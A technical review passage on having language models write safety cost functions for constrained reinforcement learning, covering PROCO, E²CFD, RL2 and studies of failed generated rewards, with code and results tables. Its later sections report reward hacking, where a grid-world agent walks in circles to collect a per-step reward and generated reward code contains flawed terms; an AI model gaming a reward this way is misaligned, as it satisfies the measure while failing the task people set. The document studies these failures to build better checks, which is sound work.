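On some tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents given the true step-by-step reward. The match between totals is only approximate, because the method has no final correction. In Qu and colleagues' method, the language model writes the features and the environment supplies the verdict, whereas a generated flag would supply the verdict. The two approaches could be combined, with one generated function defining violations and another listing the quantities that might predict them.

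Learning a dense cost from a generated flag will probably help less than these results suggest, because methods such as TraCeS help most when labels are scarce, and a program can label every step with little computation. The remaining problem is finding the steps that led to a violation, which an ordinary cost critic also tries to solve. Redistributing the cost across steps should help most when violations occur long after the steps that caused them or when the rule depends on history, if the data contain some violations.

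The label errors would also differ. RCI and TraCeS were tested with random errors, which partly average out over many episodes, whereas a bug in generated code repeats the same error every time. If the function flags violations below 0.2 m instead of 0.3 m, every approach to 0.25 m counts as safe, and the sequence model will learn to treat it as safe. Spreading the flag's cost over other steps while keeping the total the same doesn't correct such errors, so the flag needs checking first.

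## Asking a language model for a 0/1 function

PROCO, the method of Xue and colleagues, checks a generated flag before any agent trains on it. It was designed for datasets with few or no violations, such as robot recordings in which an operator usually steps in before a collision. These datasets do contain infeasible states, which are safe at that moment but lead unavoidably to a violation. Because an agent trained on such data has few or no examples of violations to learn from, PROCO adds a written rule, which a language model turns into code.

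### Three programs for one rule

The prompt begins with a request for a Python function, get_cost(observation), that returns 0 if the observation is safe and 1 otherwise. It then gives the rule, a description of the observation, and an instruction to be a little "more conservative", so that situations close to a violation can also count as unsafe.

In the Push2 task, a robot pushes a box around a floor with hazards and pillars. Under the safety rule, it is unsafe to be within 0.3 m of a hazard or to touch a pillar. The observation description given to the model identifies the 16 radar readings for hazards and the 16 for pillars, and explains that a target d metres away gives a reading of (3 − d)/3. It also states that touching a pillar won't register as a distance of zero, because pillars have a radius of up to about 0.3 m.

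GPT o4-mini wrote three programs for this rule, all with the same structure. Condensed, the third is:

```python
def get_cost(obs):
    hazards, pillars = obs[-48:-32], obs[-32:-16]
    return 1 if max(hazards) >= 0.85 or max(pillars) >= 0.80 else 0
```

Only the two thresholds differed between programs. Xue and colleagues ran each program on the recorded safe states and wanted it to flag between 10% and 30% of them.

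| Program | Hazard threshold | Pillar threshold | Safe samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | accepted, so presumably 10–30% |

The first program's comments describe its rules as conservative, but only the pillar threshold includes a margin. The hazard threshold is exactly the 0.3 m given in the text. Since no safe sample should be within 0.3 m of a hazard, the 2% presumably came from the pillar threshold.

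The feedback gave the model one percentage for the whole function and asked for a little more caution. The model widened both thresholds by 0.30 m. After being told this was too much, it narrowed both by 0.15 m. The feedback did not indicate which threshold needed to move. Reporting the percentage for each rule separately would have helped.

This is a bisection search, which doesn't need a language model. The model was useful for finding the right 32 numbers in the observation and converting metres into radar readings. After that, a few lines of ordinary code could have set the thresholds to flag exactly 20% of the safe samples.

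*Don't Do That!* (2025) uses a similar prompt for a different purpose. A language model turns a rule, such as avoiding the hot zone around a fireplace, into a Python function that returns True or False, and a path planner then finds a route that complies with the rule. The prompt fixes the function's signature and includes every number the rule needs. According to the paper, this leaves the model little room to deviate and effectively avoids hallucinations. That claim seems too strong, because PROCO's prompt also fixes the function's name and its two return values, and the thresholds still took three attempts. A flag suits a planner, though, since a planner only needs to distinguish forbidden points from allowed ones and doesn't learn from the cost.

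### When the literal rule misses violations

In the Walker2d task, a two-legged robot must not exceed a speed of 2.3415. The first program flagged any speed within 5% of the limit and caught 98 of 100 known violations. The second used a 10% margin and caught 99. The third used a 15% margin, which put the threshold at 1.99, and the search ended with that program.

The programs missed violations because the observation gives the robot's speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have been moving faster during the step. In one of the 100 violations, the robot evidently ended the step more than 10% below the speed limit. A program that applied the written limit exactly to the observed speed would have missed that violation too.

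In Push2, the buffer gives earlier warning but forbids some behaviour that the rule permits. In Walker2d, it also corrects for a poor measurement, so the flag catches more of the real violations, but the robot can't run at a steady 2.1 even though the rule allows it. The text alone isn't enough to choose between a 5% and a 15% margin, because the right margin depends on how far the speed can drop within a step.

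A margin can't make up for every gap in the observation. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't be used if the observation doesn't reveal, directly or indirectly, what the rule depends on. They also limit it to numerical observations because they consider vision-language models too inaccurate to write costs for images and too expensive to judge every sample. *Code-as-Monitor* (2024) may offer a way to handle images when monitoring a robot. It reduces the relevant objects to simple geometric elements, and a vision-language model writes code that checks constraints while the robot works. Using such code as a training cost would still require extracting those elements from every image the agent learns from.

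### What the checks accept

A generated function has to pass two checks. It must first flag all 100 unsafe samples that Xue and colleagues set aside. If it does, they measure the share of recorded safe samples it flags, which must fall between 10% and 30%. After a failure, the result goes back to the model, which writes a new version, for up to 10 rounds. If no version passes, PROCO uses the one that caught the most unsafe samples and came closest to the target range on the safe ones, even if it misses some known violations.

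The second check measures how cautious the function is, so it rejects functions that are too accurate. A perfect translation of the rule would fail because it would flag none of the safe samples.

The target range also makes the buffer depend on how close to hazards people drove when collecting the data. A narrow buffer would flag 10% of their safe samples if they often drove close, but the same target would require a much wider buffer if they kept well away, even with the same rule and the same danger. The Push2 thresholds of 0.45 m and 0.60 m therefore reflect the driving in the recordings as much as the hazards.

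This caution limits the effect of prediction errors, which build up as PROCO's learned models simulate unsafe situations missing from the recordings. The generated flag labels the simulated states. Xue and colleagues derive a lower bound on the danger value that the solver learns for an infeasible state. With margins of −1 and +1 and a discount of 0.99, that bound stays positive for prediction errors of up to about 0.5 per step if the violation is one step away, but only below about 0.045 per step if it is ten steps away.

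PROCO has other safeguards besides the widened threshold. In the main experiments, its simulations last only one step. When Xue and colleagues lengthened them to five, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 4.41, almost entirely because of the navigation tasks, where the models predict less accurately. PROCO also flags a simulated state if any of its five best models predicts an unsafe one.

### Results on 17 tasks

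Xue and colleagues divide costs by 10 and count an agent as safe if the result is at most 1. If each violating step has a cost of 1, an agent can break the rule on up to ten steps per episode and still count as safe, even though the training target is zero. They scale reward so that 0 is the lowest return in the recorded data and 1 is the highest.

The tests cover 12 navigation tasks with the Point and Car robots and five speed-limit tasks, all from Safety-Gymnasium. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, with 20 episodes per seed. The training data contained no violations.

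The main version of PROCO builds on FISOR, a reachability solver. FISOR alone had an average cost of 10.70 and a reward of 0.50, and was safe on none of the 17 tasks. With PROCO, its cost fell to 0.60 and its reward to 0.14, and it was safe on 15 tasks.

That is a very large gain in safety, but many of the resulting agents do little. On five tasks the reward was 0.02 or less, about the same as in the worst recorded episode. On the first Car Button task, where the robot has to press the correct buttons, cost fell from 28.01 to 0.60, but reward also fell from 0.47 to −0.03, and an agent that presses hardly any buttons has few chances to press the wrong one. The method did better on the first Point Goal task, where cost fell from 5.70 to 0.96 and reward from 0.73 to 0.35.

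FISOR was also at a disadvantage because it had to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe without any unsafe examples. With a tenth of the benchmark's unsafe data restored, its average cost was still about 7, compared with about 0.75 for PROCO. With all of it restored, PROCO was safer than FISOR but got less reward.

To find out what each part contributed, Xue and colleagues removed them one at a time:

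| Version | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No conservative instruction | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No checks or feedback | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No simulated data | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Recorded data not relabelled with the generated flag | 1.01 | 0.17 |

Removing either the instruction or the feedback more than doubled the cost. Both seem to matter because the instruction to be cautious doesn't specify how much caution to add, and the model's first Push2 program added none for hazards.

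On average, more rounds of feedback lowered the cost, from 1.45 with no rounds to 1.35 with one, 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten. Results on individual tasks were less consistent. On the second Car Push task, the cost rose from 1.19 with no feedback to 3.77 with five rounds, then dropped to 0.04 with ten. Because each task had three seeds, the averages are more reliable than the result for any single task.

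The benefit of the conservative instruction was uneven too. Without it, the cost was higher on ten tasks, lower on five and the same on two. Three tasks account for about 60% of the average difference. On the second Point Push task, the instruction cut the cost from 3.98 to 0.30 with no loss of reward. With the HalfCheetah robot, the instruction lowered the reward from 0.81 to 0.48, although the cost was zero with or without it.

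It isn't clear whether the version without the instruction still had to flag 10% to 30% of safe samples. If it did, the feedback would have widened its thresholds anyway, and the comparison understates the effect of a buffer.

The rest of the wording mattered less. Leaving out the statement that the model is an expert programmer raised the cost only from 0.60 to 0.68. Gemini 2.5 Pro did as well as GPT o4-mini, with a cost of 0.61, while DeepSeek R1 reached 0.97. All three models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

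### The same method with other solvers

Xue and colleagues also combined PROCO with five other solvers. CAPS and LSPC used PROCO's reachability values, as FISOR did. For CPQ, BCQ-Lagrangian and COptiDICE, which are designed to limit an average total cost, they tested the effect of adding PROCO's simulated data.

| Solver | Cost alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward alone | Reward with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
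|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 8 of 17 |
| CPQ | 17.58 | 4.33 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 4 of 17 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 8.66 | 3.08 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 2 of 17 |
| COptiDICE | 3.37 | 2.95 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1 of 17 |

Every solver violated the constraints less on average with PROCO, but the last three were still far from safe. CPQ's improvement looks the largest among those three, though HalfCheetah accounted for about two-fifths of it. CPQ also lost most of its reward. COptiDICE barely changed.

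Xue and colleagues conclude that solvers built around reachability suit this problem better, and the results fit that conclusion. CAPS is the most interesting case because it was designed for average budgets and became much safer once it used reachability values. But the solvers also differ in how they learn a policy from recordings, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from taking the worst future cost instead of the sum. It does show that a carefully checked flag isn't enough by itself, and that the choice of solver changed the final cost more than the conservative instruction did.

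### Testing a flag as a classifier

A 0/1 function sorts states into two groups, so an engineer can test it like any other classifier. Given some states labelled safe or unsafe, the engineer counts how many unsafe states the function misses and how many safe ones it flags. This requires no training or choice of budget. For PROCO, ten rounds of writing and checking took at most 0.20 hours, compared with 1.88 hours to train one policy. AutoCost's search was much slower because it had to train agents on every candidate.

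A graded cost is harder to test in this way, because somebody would have to label severity as well.

A function that catches all 100 unsafe samples may still miss other violations. One that misses 1% of violations has a 37% chance of passing (0.99^100), and one that misses 3% has a 5% chance. These figures assume the samples are independent, but states from the same episode resemble each other, so 100 of them may provide far less information than 100 separate incidents.

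The samples should also cover every part of the rule. Suppose 1% of the violations in Push2 are pillar contacts. A random set of 100 violations then has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case a function that ignored pillars could catch every sample. It would be safer to test the function on a separate set of violations for each part of the rule.

When a function is tested repeatedly on the same samples, it can also pass by fitting those samples instead of the rule. PROCO limits this by sending the model only percentages, so the model can't write special cases for particular states. But the model still adjusts a margin until the function catches every sample, and in Walker2d a single sample forced the final increase from 10% to 15%. A second set of labelled states, used only once at the end, would show whether the margin works on new states.

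Labels for individual states aren't always available. *AutoSpec* (2026) deals with this problem in safety rules for software agents that run on language models. Its rules are logical combinations of simple true/false conditions, with 16 to 24 conditions available in each domain. A rule fires on individual events, but the safety labels apply to whole records of an agent's activity, and *AutoSpec* learns rules that classify those records correctly. An engineer could similarly test a generated cost on labelled episodes by checking that it fires at least once in each unsafe episode and never in a safe one. This test is coarser than checking individual states, because a flag can fire on the wrong step of an unsafe episode and still pass.

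### Binary does not mean literal

A cost function that returns only 0 or 1 can still be stricter than the rule it translates. PROCO's final Push2 program has a binary output, but its hazard threshold is 1.5 times the distance given in the text, so it forbids 2.25 times the floor area around each hazard.

PROCO's budget is zero, so a function that flags 20% of the recorded safe samples forbids a fifth of what the robots did safely. Adding the conservative instruction lowered average reward only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.14. Most of the drop from FISOR's 0.50 must have other causes, one being that FISOR earned much of its reward while breaking the rules. But the average obscures cases such as HalfCheetah, and the loss could be larger for a robot that has to work in the strip between 0.30 m and 0.45 m.

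PROCO's evaluation at least exposes this trade, because Xue and colleagues compare agents by the environment's cost and reward, whatever flag they trained on.

The Walker2d programs suggest a simple improvement. They take the margin as a separate argument, so anyone can set it to zero and recover the rule as written. The Push2 programs bury the margin in their thresholds. A prompt could require the first arrangement:

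```python
def get_cost(obs, buffer=0.0):          # buffer in metres
    nearest = 3.0 * (1.0 - max(obs[-48:-32]))
    return 1 if nearest < 0.3 + buffer else 0
```

The engineer can test the translation by setting the buffer to zero. The function should then catch the labelled hazard violations and flag almost no safe states. The engineer can then choose a buffer for training and report it. If the zero-buffer version misses violations, as it would in Walker2d, the problem is in the observation, and some of the buffer corrects for it.

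### The margin that PROCO left out

Xue and colleagues justify a two-valued cost by saying that a continuous margin is often unavailable. This is roughly true of pillar contacts in Push2, since the radar doesn't show exactly when the robot touches a pillar, but it isn't true of the hazards. The `nearest` line in the code above already computes a distance, and 0.3 minus that distance is an approximate signed margin. Radar readings of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give margins of −0.15, 0 and 0.15 m. Walker2d is simpler still, because the margin is the observed speed minus 2.3415, with the error that the programs had to allow for.

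PROCO's main solver uses reachability, so it could accept such a margin directly. This might make the widened threshold unnecessary, but the threshold might still be needed because discounting delays the warning for shallow violations and the prediction errors would remain.

The reported ablations vary the instruction, the feedback, the simulated data and the language model, but every version uses a 0/1 function. The missing experiment would keep FISOR, the recordings and the prediction models fixed, and compare the literal flag, the widened flag and the approximate margin on the tasks where the observation includes a distance or a speed. The margin's sign would also need checking.

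## Asking a language model for a graded function

PROCO's prompt restricts the output to 0 or 1, so the language model only has to write the condition that sets the flag to 1. If the user asks for a graded function instead, the model's code must also specify which quantities the cost depends on, how steeply it rises and its units. Few researchers have tried this, and an early attempt from 2024 removed the cost budget.

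### How E²CFD builds a cost function

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E²CFD*, proposed what they believed was the first method for designing costs for safe reinforcement learning with a language model. One round goes like this:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, the safety requirement and the code of the original reward and cost functions. It writes several new cost functions, and people add some imperfect ones of their own.
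2. A syntax test rejects code that won't run. A person then rejects functions that clearly contradict the safety requirement.
3. Agents train briefly on each remaining function, and a scoring function, which the language model also writes, rates the results.
4. The method multiplies each cost function by its normalised score and adds up the results: f = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_n f_n.
5. An agent trains on f. If f is the best sum so far, the language model receives it as a starting point for the next round.

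The published description of the prompt doesn't restrict the output to 0 and 1, and the weighted sum can be graded even if every candidate is a binary flag. For example, three equally weighted flags with thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m add up to 1/3 at 0.45 m, 2/3 at 0.35 m and 1 inside 0.3 m.

The weights don't reliably show how much each function contributes to the penalty, because the method normalises the scores but not the functions' outputs. Suppose one function returns 1 inside a hazard and scores 0.7, while another returns the depth in centimetres and scores 0.3. At a depth of 10 cm, the first contributes 0.7 and the second 3.0, so the function with the lower score supplies about 80% of the penalty.

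### What folding the cost into the reward gives up

E²CFD adds the finished function to the reward,

R_new(s, a) = R(s, a) + C(s, a),

and trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. The method itself therefore has no budget and no multiplier. As the equation stands, C must also be negative at hazards to work as a penalty. A constrained solver would treat those negative values as credit, so anyone reusing the function there would have to flip its sign.

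Wang, Ma and colleagues compare this step to Lagrangian methods, but those also adjust the penalty against a budget during training.

A fixed penalty can stop working when the reward changes. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard gains an agent 2 units of reward and takes 4 violating steps. A penalty of 0.6 per step is enough to deter the agent, because it totals 2.4. If a bonus for fast deliveries later raises the shortcut's gain to 3, the agent will start cutting through the hazard, even though the safety rule hasn't changed.

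The scoring function could reintroduce a limit. For example, Wang, Ma and colleagues describe a score that equals the reward if the cost return is within a limit and a large negative number otherwise. But E²CFD leaves the actual score to the language model. Also, any score can only be used to choose among the functions tried, whereas a multiplier can settle on a penalty between them.

Any standard algorithm can train on a reward that includes the cost, but the user can no longer specify how much violation to allow. In *HASARD* (2025), the benchmark of first-person visual tasks, PPO trained on reward minus cost balanced the two, with no guarantee of staying under the cost threshold. Lagrangian PPO stayed close to the threshold but often had the lowest reward, and the PID version met the threshold consistently.

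### One task with fixed hazards

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested E²CFD on one Goal task with the Point robot, using three random seeds. The robot started in random places, but the hazards never moved, and an episode ended when the robot reached the goal. Hazard exposure in the table is the average number of exposures per episode. "Early" and "late" refer to how far training had gone when E²CFD scored the functions.

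| Method | Scoring function | Scored | Task completion | Hazard exposure | Training time relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | – | 1.000 | 0.220 | 1.000 |
| E²CFD | first | late | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.597 |
| E²CFD | first | early | 1.000 | 0.023 | 1.084 |
| E²CFD | second | late | 0.867 | 0.013 | 1.792 |
| E²CFD | second | early | 1.000 | 0.039 | 1.114 |

Every version greatly reduced exposure. Late scoring with the first function eliminated it but took 60% longer to train than PPO. The second scoring function did worse, although the drop in task completion to 0.867 could come from a single bad seed (two seeds at 1.00 and one at 0.60 would give that average).

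The early-scoring time of 1.084 is surprisingly low. If it covers the whole search and the short runs were sequential, scoring every candidate took only 8% as long as one PPO run, so the scores would be based on very little training.

The task was also easy. PPO, which ignores cost, completed every episode and stayed out of the hazards in at least 78% of them. With a fixed layout, a cost function can work just by assigning cost to the right places on the floor. Such a function would be useless in the standard task, where the hazards move between episodes.

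Wang, Ma and colleagues separately compared E²CFD with five constrained algorithms, setting a cost limit of 10 and then 0 for those algorithms only. E²CFD had a much lower cost than the algorithms with a limit of 10, but this is weak evidence that it is safer, because they were not required to go far below 10. In the fairer comparison, with a limit of 0, E²CFD came closest to zero violations while still doing the task well. CPO had a better spread of costs across episodes but did very badly at reaching the goal.

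The results also don't show what a language model can do alone, because people contributed functions to the starting set and screened the generated ones.

### What the heat maps show

Wang, Ma and colleagues plot the cost functions as heat maps over the positions of the hazards and the goal. They conclude that E²CFD's functions, like the hand-designed ones, single out the dangerous areas.

The position maps are useful evidence that the generated costs respond sensibly to position. They are weak evidence of how graded the code was, because a smooth slope and several overlapping flags can produce similar maps. They also can't show whether the cost depends on speed or direction, and the paper's text quotes no generated function that would answer these questions.

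Wang, Ma and colleagues remark that the emphasis on safety near the goal in the maps may also affect the agent's policy. Their prompt gives the model the task's objectives so that it can choose components for the cost, so the functions may contain terms about the task as well as the hazards. This may do no harm in a method that adds everything to the reward, but under a budget, such terms would use up allowance meant for violations.

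### Penalties that rise correctly but too slowly

In *RL2*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) also had a language model, qwen-max, write graded penalties, which they subtracted from the reward. Their agents managed generators, solar panels and batteries in two simulated electricity networks, one with 33 connection points (buses) and one with 69. The voltage at each bus had to stay within 5% of its nominal value, and no line could exceed its capacity. Qwen-max wrote one Python function for each rule.

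Before training, the method tested each function in two ways. It ran the code, then fed it a list of voltages or power flows to see whether the penalty rose as the violations got worse. The first functions did rise with severity, but agents trained on them still broke the voltage rule often. Yang and colleagues measured this separately, as the share of buses outside the permitted range, and gave the results to the language model so that it could revise its functions. Over several rounds, the violations almost disappeared:

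| Network | Violation rate, first functions | Violation rate, final functions | Operating cost, first functions | Operating cost, final functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 8.50% | 0.14% | 15.04 | 15.12 |
| 69 buses | 4.53% | 0.11% | 25.73 | 30.38 |

In the smaller network, the number of buses out of range, counted every quarter of an hour, fell from about 270 a day to about 4. This improvement barely raised the operating cost there, but in the larger network it raised the cost by 18%. The figures are averages over five seeds and may be somewhat optimistic, because the language model seems to have received feedback from the same test day used for the results.

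A function can therefore increase with severity and still be far too weak, partly because of the reward formula, which is outside the generated code. The formula averages the voltage penalty over all buses, so one bus out of range counts less than half as much in the 69-bus network as in the 33-bus one. A prompt that gives only the voltage limits omits this averaging, so the engineer should include the formula as well.

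### Generated graded costs under a budget

No published study seems to have trained an agent under an explicit budget on a graded cost written by a language model. Several studies have all but one of these elements.

*CoRAL* (2026) asks a language model for a graded cost, but a planner uses it to choose a robot arm's movements. The prompt requires a weighted sum of terms for distance to the goal, control effort, time and, where relevant, contact, alignment or force. In optimal control, "cost" means everything the controller should minimise, including failure to make progress. A user who asks for a cost function without explaining the narrower meaning used in constrained reinforcement learning could easily get this broader kind. If the robot is 1 m from the goal on average, the distance term alone could add 1,000 over an episode, far above a budget of 25.

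Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, use smooth safety costs in a constrained problem, partly because an exploring agent can learn from a hard limit only whether it was violated. But they wrote the costs themselves and used the language model to correct some of the agent's recorded actions. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts rules in temporal logic, a formal language for order and timing, into costs with a separate limit and multiplier for each rule. A fixed procedure does the conversion, so no language model has to write the cost.

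### Failures of generated reward code

Direct evidence is lacking, so research on generated rewards is the best guide to what can go wrong. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) mostly used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write extra rewards for PPO agents in small grid worlds. Their results show which mistakes a language model makes in graded code, but not how a constrained solver would respond to them.

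One task required the agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, accumulating reward. It finished the task only about 5% of the time. Wang, Tang and colleagues call this reward flooding.

A cost function could contain the same mistake in either direction. If it adds 0.02 on every step, the total over a 1,000-step episode is 20, which leaves only 5 of a budget of 25 for real violations. If it subtracts 0.02 for each safe step, the agent can break the rule on about 44 steps and stay within the budget.

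Reward terms can also work against each other. When Wang, Tang and colleagues added the generated reward to a standard bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, success on the key-and-door task fell from 58.3% to 0.1%. The bonus alone also gave 0.1%, so the bonus probably outweighed the generated reward.

In a safety cost, staying clear of hazards might conflict with not standing still. If the code adds 0.2 for each step near a hazard and 0.5 for each step at low speed, a robot beside a hazard reduces its cost by speeding past it. A multiplier can't correct this because it scales both terms equally.

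Some functions used the wrong numbers for actions or read data fields that didn't exist. These errors depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt described the interface completely, every function used to train agents passed an automated check for these errors.

The task closest to following a safety rule is crossing a room without stepping in lava. Agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no extra reward and 38.2% with a generated one. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, though it is one of many comparisons in the paper. Three rounds of feedback raised the success rate for generated rewards to 54.4%, still below the rate with no extra reward.

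Functions generated from the same prompt also varied widely in performance. On the key-and-door task, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across ten generated functions, compared with 0.3 points when only the random seed for training changed. A fair comparison of flags and graded costs would therefore need many generated functions of each form, because a single unusually good or bad function could decide the result.

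Newer models and more detailed prompts help. With a prompt that described the interface and warned of common mistakes, Claude Opus 5's first attempts averaged 91.1% on the key-and-door task and 84.2% on a harder one. Some of its functions must still have failed or done poorly.

### Checks for a graded function

A graded function needs more checks than a flag, because it can pick out exactly the right states and still give them the wrong amounts. For a hinge cost on the rule "stay 0.3 m from hazards", a few lines cover the basics:

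```python
def check_hinge(cost):                                  # distance in metres
    unsafe = [cost(i / 100) for i in range(30)]         # 0.00 to 0.29 m
    safe = [cost(i / 100) for i in range(30, 301)]      # 0.30 to 3.00 m
    assert abs(cost(0.10) - 0.20) < 1e-6                # units
    assert all(a > b for a, b in zip(unsafe, unsafe[1:]))   # deeper costs more
    assert unsafe[-1] > 0                               # shallow violations cost something
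    assert all(c == 0 for c in safe)                    # keeping the rule is free
```

The units test compares one value with an answer worked out by hand. A function that measures depth in centimetres returns 20 instead of 0.20 and fails. An error in units can alter how fast the multiplier changes by a factor of thousands.

Reference values also work for costs with no natural unit. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, has a hand-written cost for planning too many generators in a region. This cost is a fixed penalty plus a multiple of the squared excess. The benchmark adds it to penalties for other violations, such as unmet demand. The total has no natural unit, but an engineer can still calculate what the penalty should be for one or two extra generators.

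The monotonicity test checks that the cost rises with the margin. It should require a strict rise inside the limit, because a function that always returns 0 would pass a test that only checks that the cost never falls. Generated functions usually take the whole observation instead of a single distance, so the engineer has to vary the hazard reading while holding everything else fixed. It is just as useful to move the goal while holding the hazard fixed. If the cost changes, the model has mixed the task into the safety cost.

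The engineer should also check the largest value the function can return. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) uses a hand-written cost that rises smoothly as a drone nears an obstacle but stays bounded, so that a few severe violations don't dominate training. A bounded cost may level off for deep violations, in which case the engineer should relax the requirement that it strictly increase there.

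The last line of the code rejects any function with a buffer. If the user has asked for a buffer, the test should start at the buffer's outer edge, and the engineer should also measure the total cost of some recorded safe episodes. PROCO measures the share of safe states with a cost above zero, but that isn't enough for a graded function because those costs can be tiny or large. A safe episode that uses 1% of the budget is harmless, but one that uses 80% tightly restricts what the agent can do.

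A function can pass all these tests and still let the wrong policies meet the cost budget, so the final check compares it with a separate violation flag over whole episodes. The engineer takes perhaps ten policies, from reckless to very cautious, and records the generated cost return and the number of violating steps for each. Some differences in ranking are expected if the graded cost is meant to reflect severity. The engineer looks for any policy that meets the budget but has more violations than the user would accept. A policy that exceeds the budget with few violations suggests that the function contains a buffer or a misplaced term.

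The policies used to test a generated function should include one trained on that function. Policies trained on anything else probably wouldn't learn to walk in circles to collect reward, so older recordings wouldn't reveal that loophole.

This comparison is meaningful only if the separate flag works. Wang, Tang and colleagues used a similar check, which warned the language model of reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. In two running and hopping tasks with no definition of success, the program recorded every episode as a failure, so the warning appeared every time and the model kept removing useful parts of its reward.

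When a function fails a check, the feedback should include the kind of mistake as well as the numbers. On the harder grid-world task, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the prompt gave the model only performance figures between attempts, and 70.7% when it also listed common failures. Adding an automatic diagnosis raised the rate to 86.7%, but that gain was not statistically significant. For a graded safety cost, the list of common failures could include negative values, penalties on safe steps, mixed units and terms about the goal, though it is untested whether such a list would help as much there.
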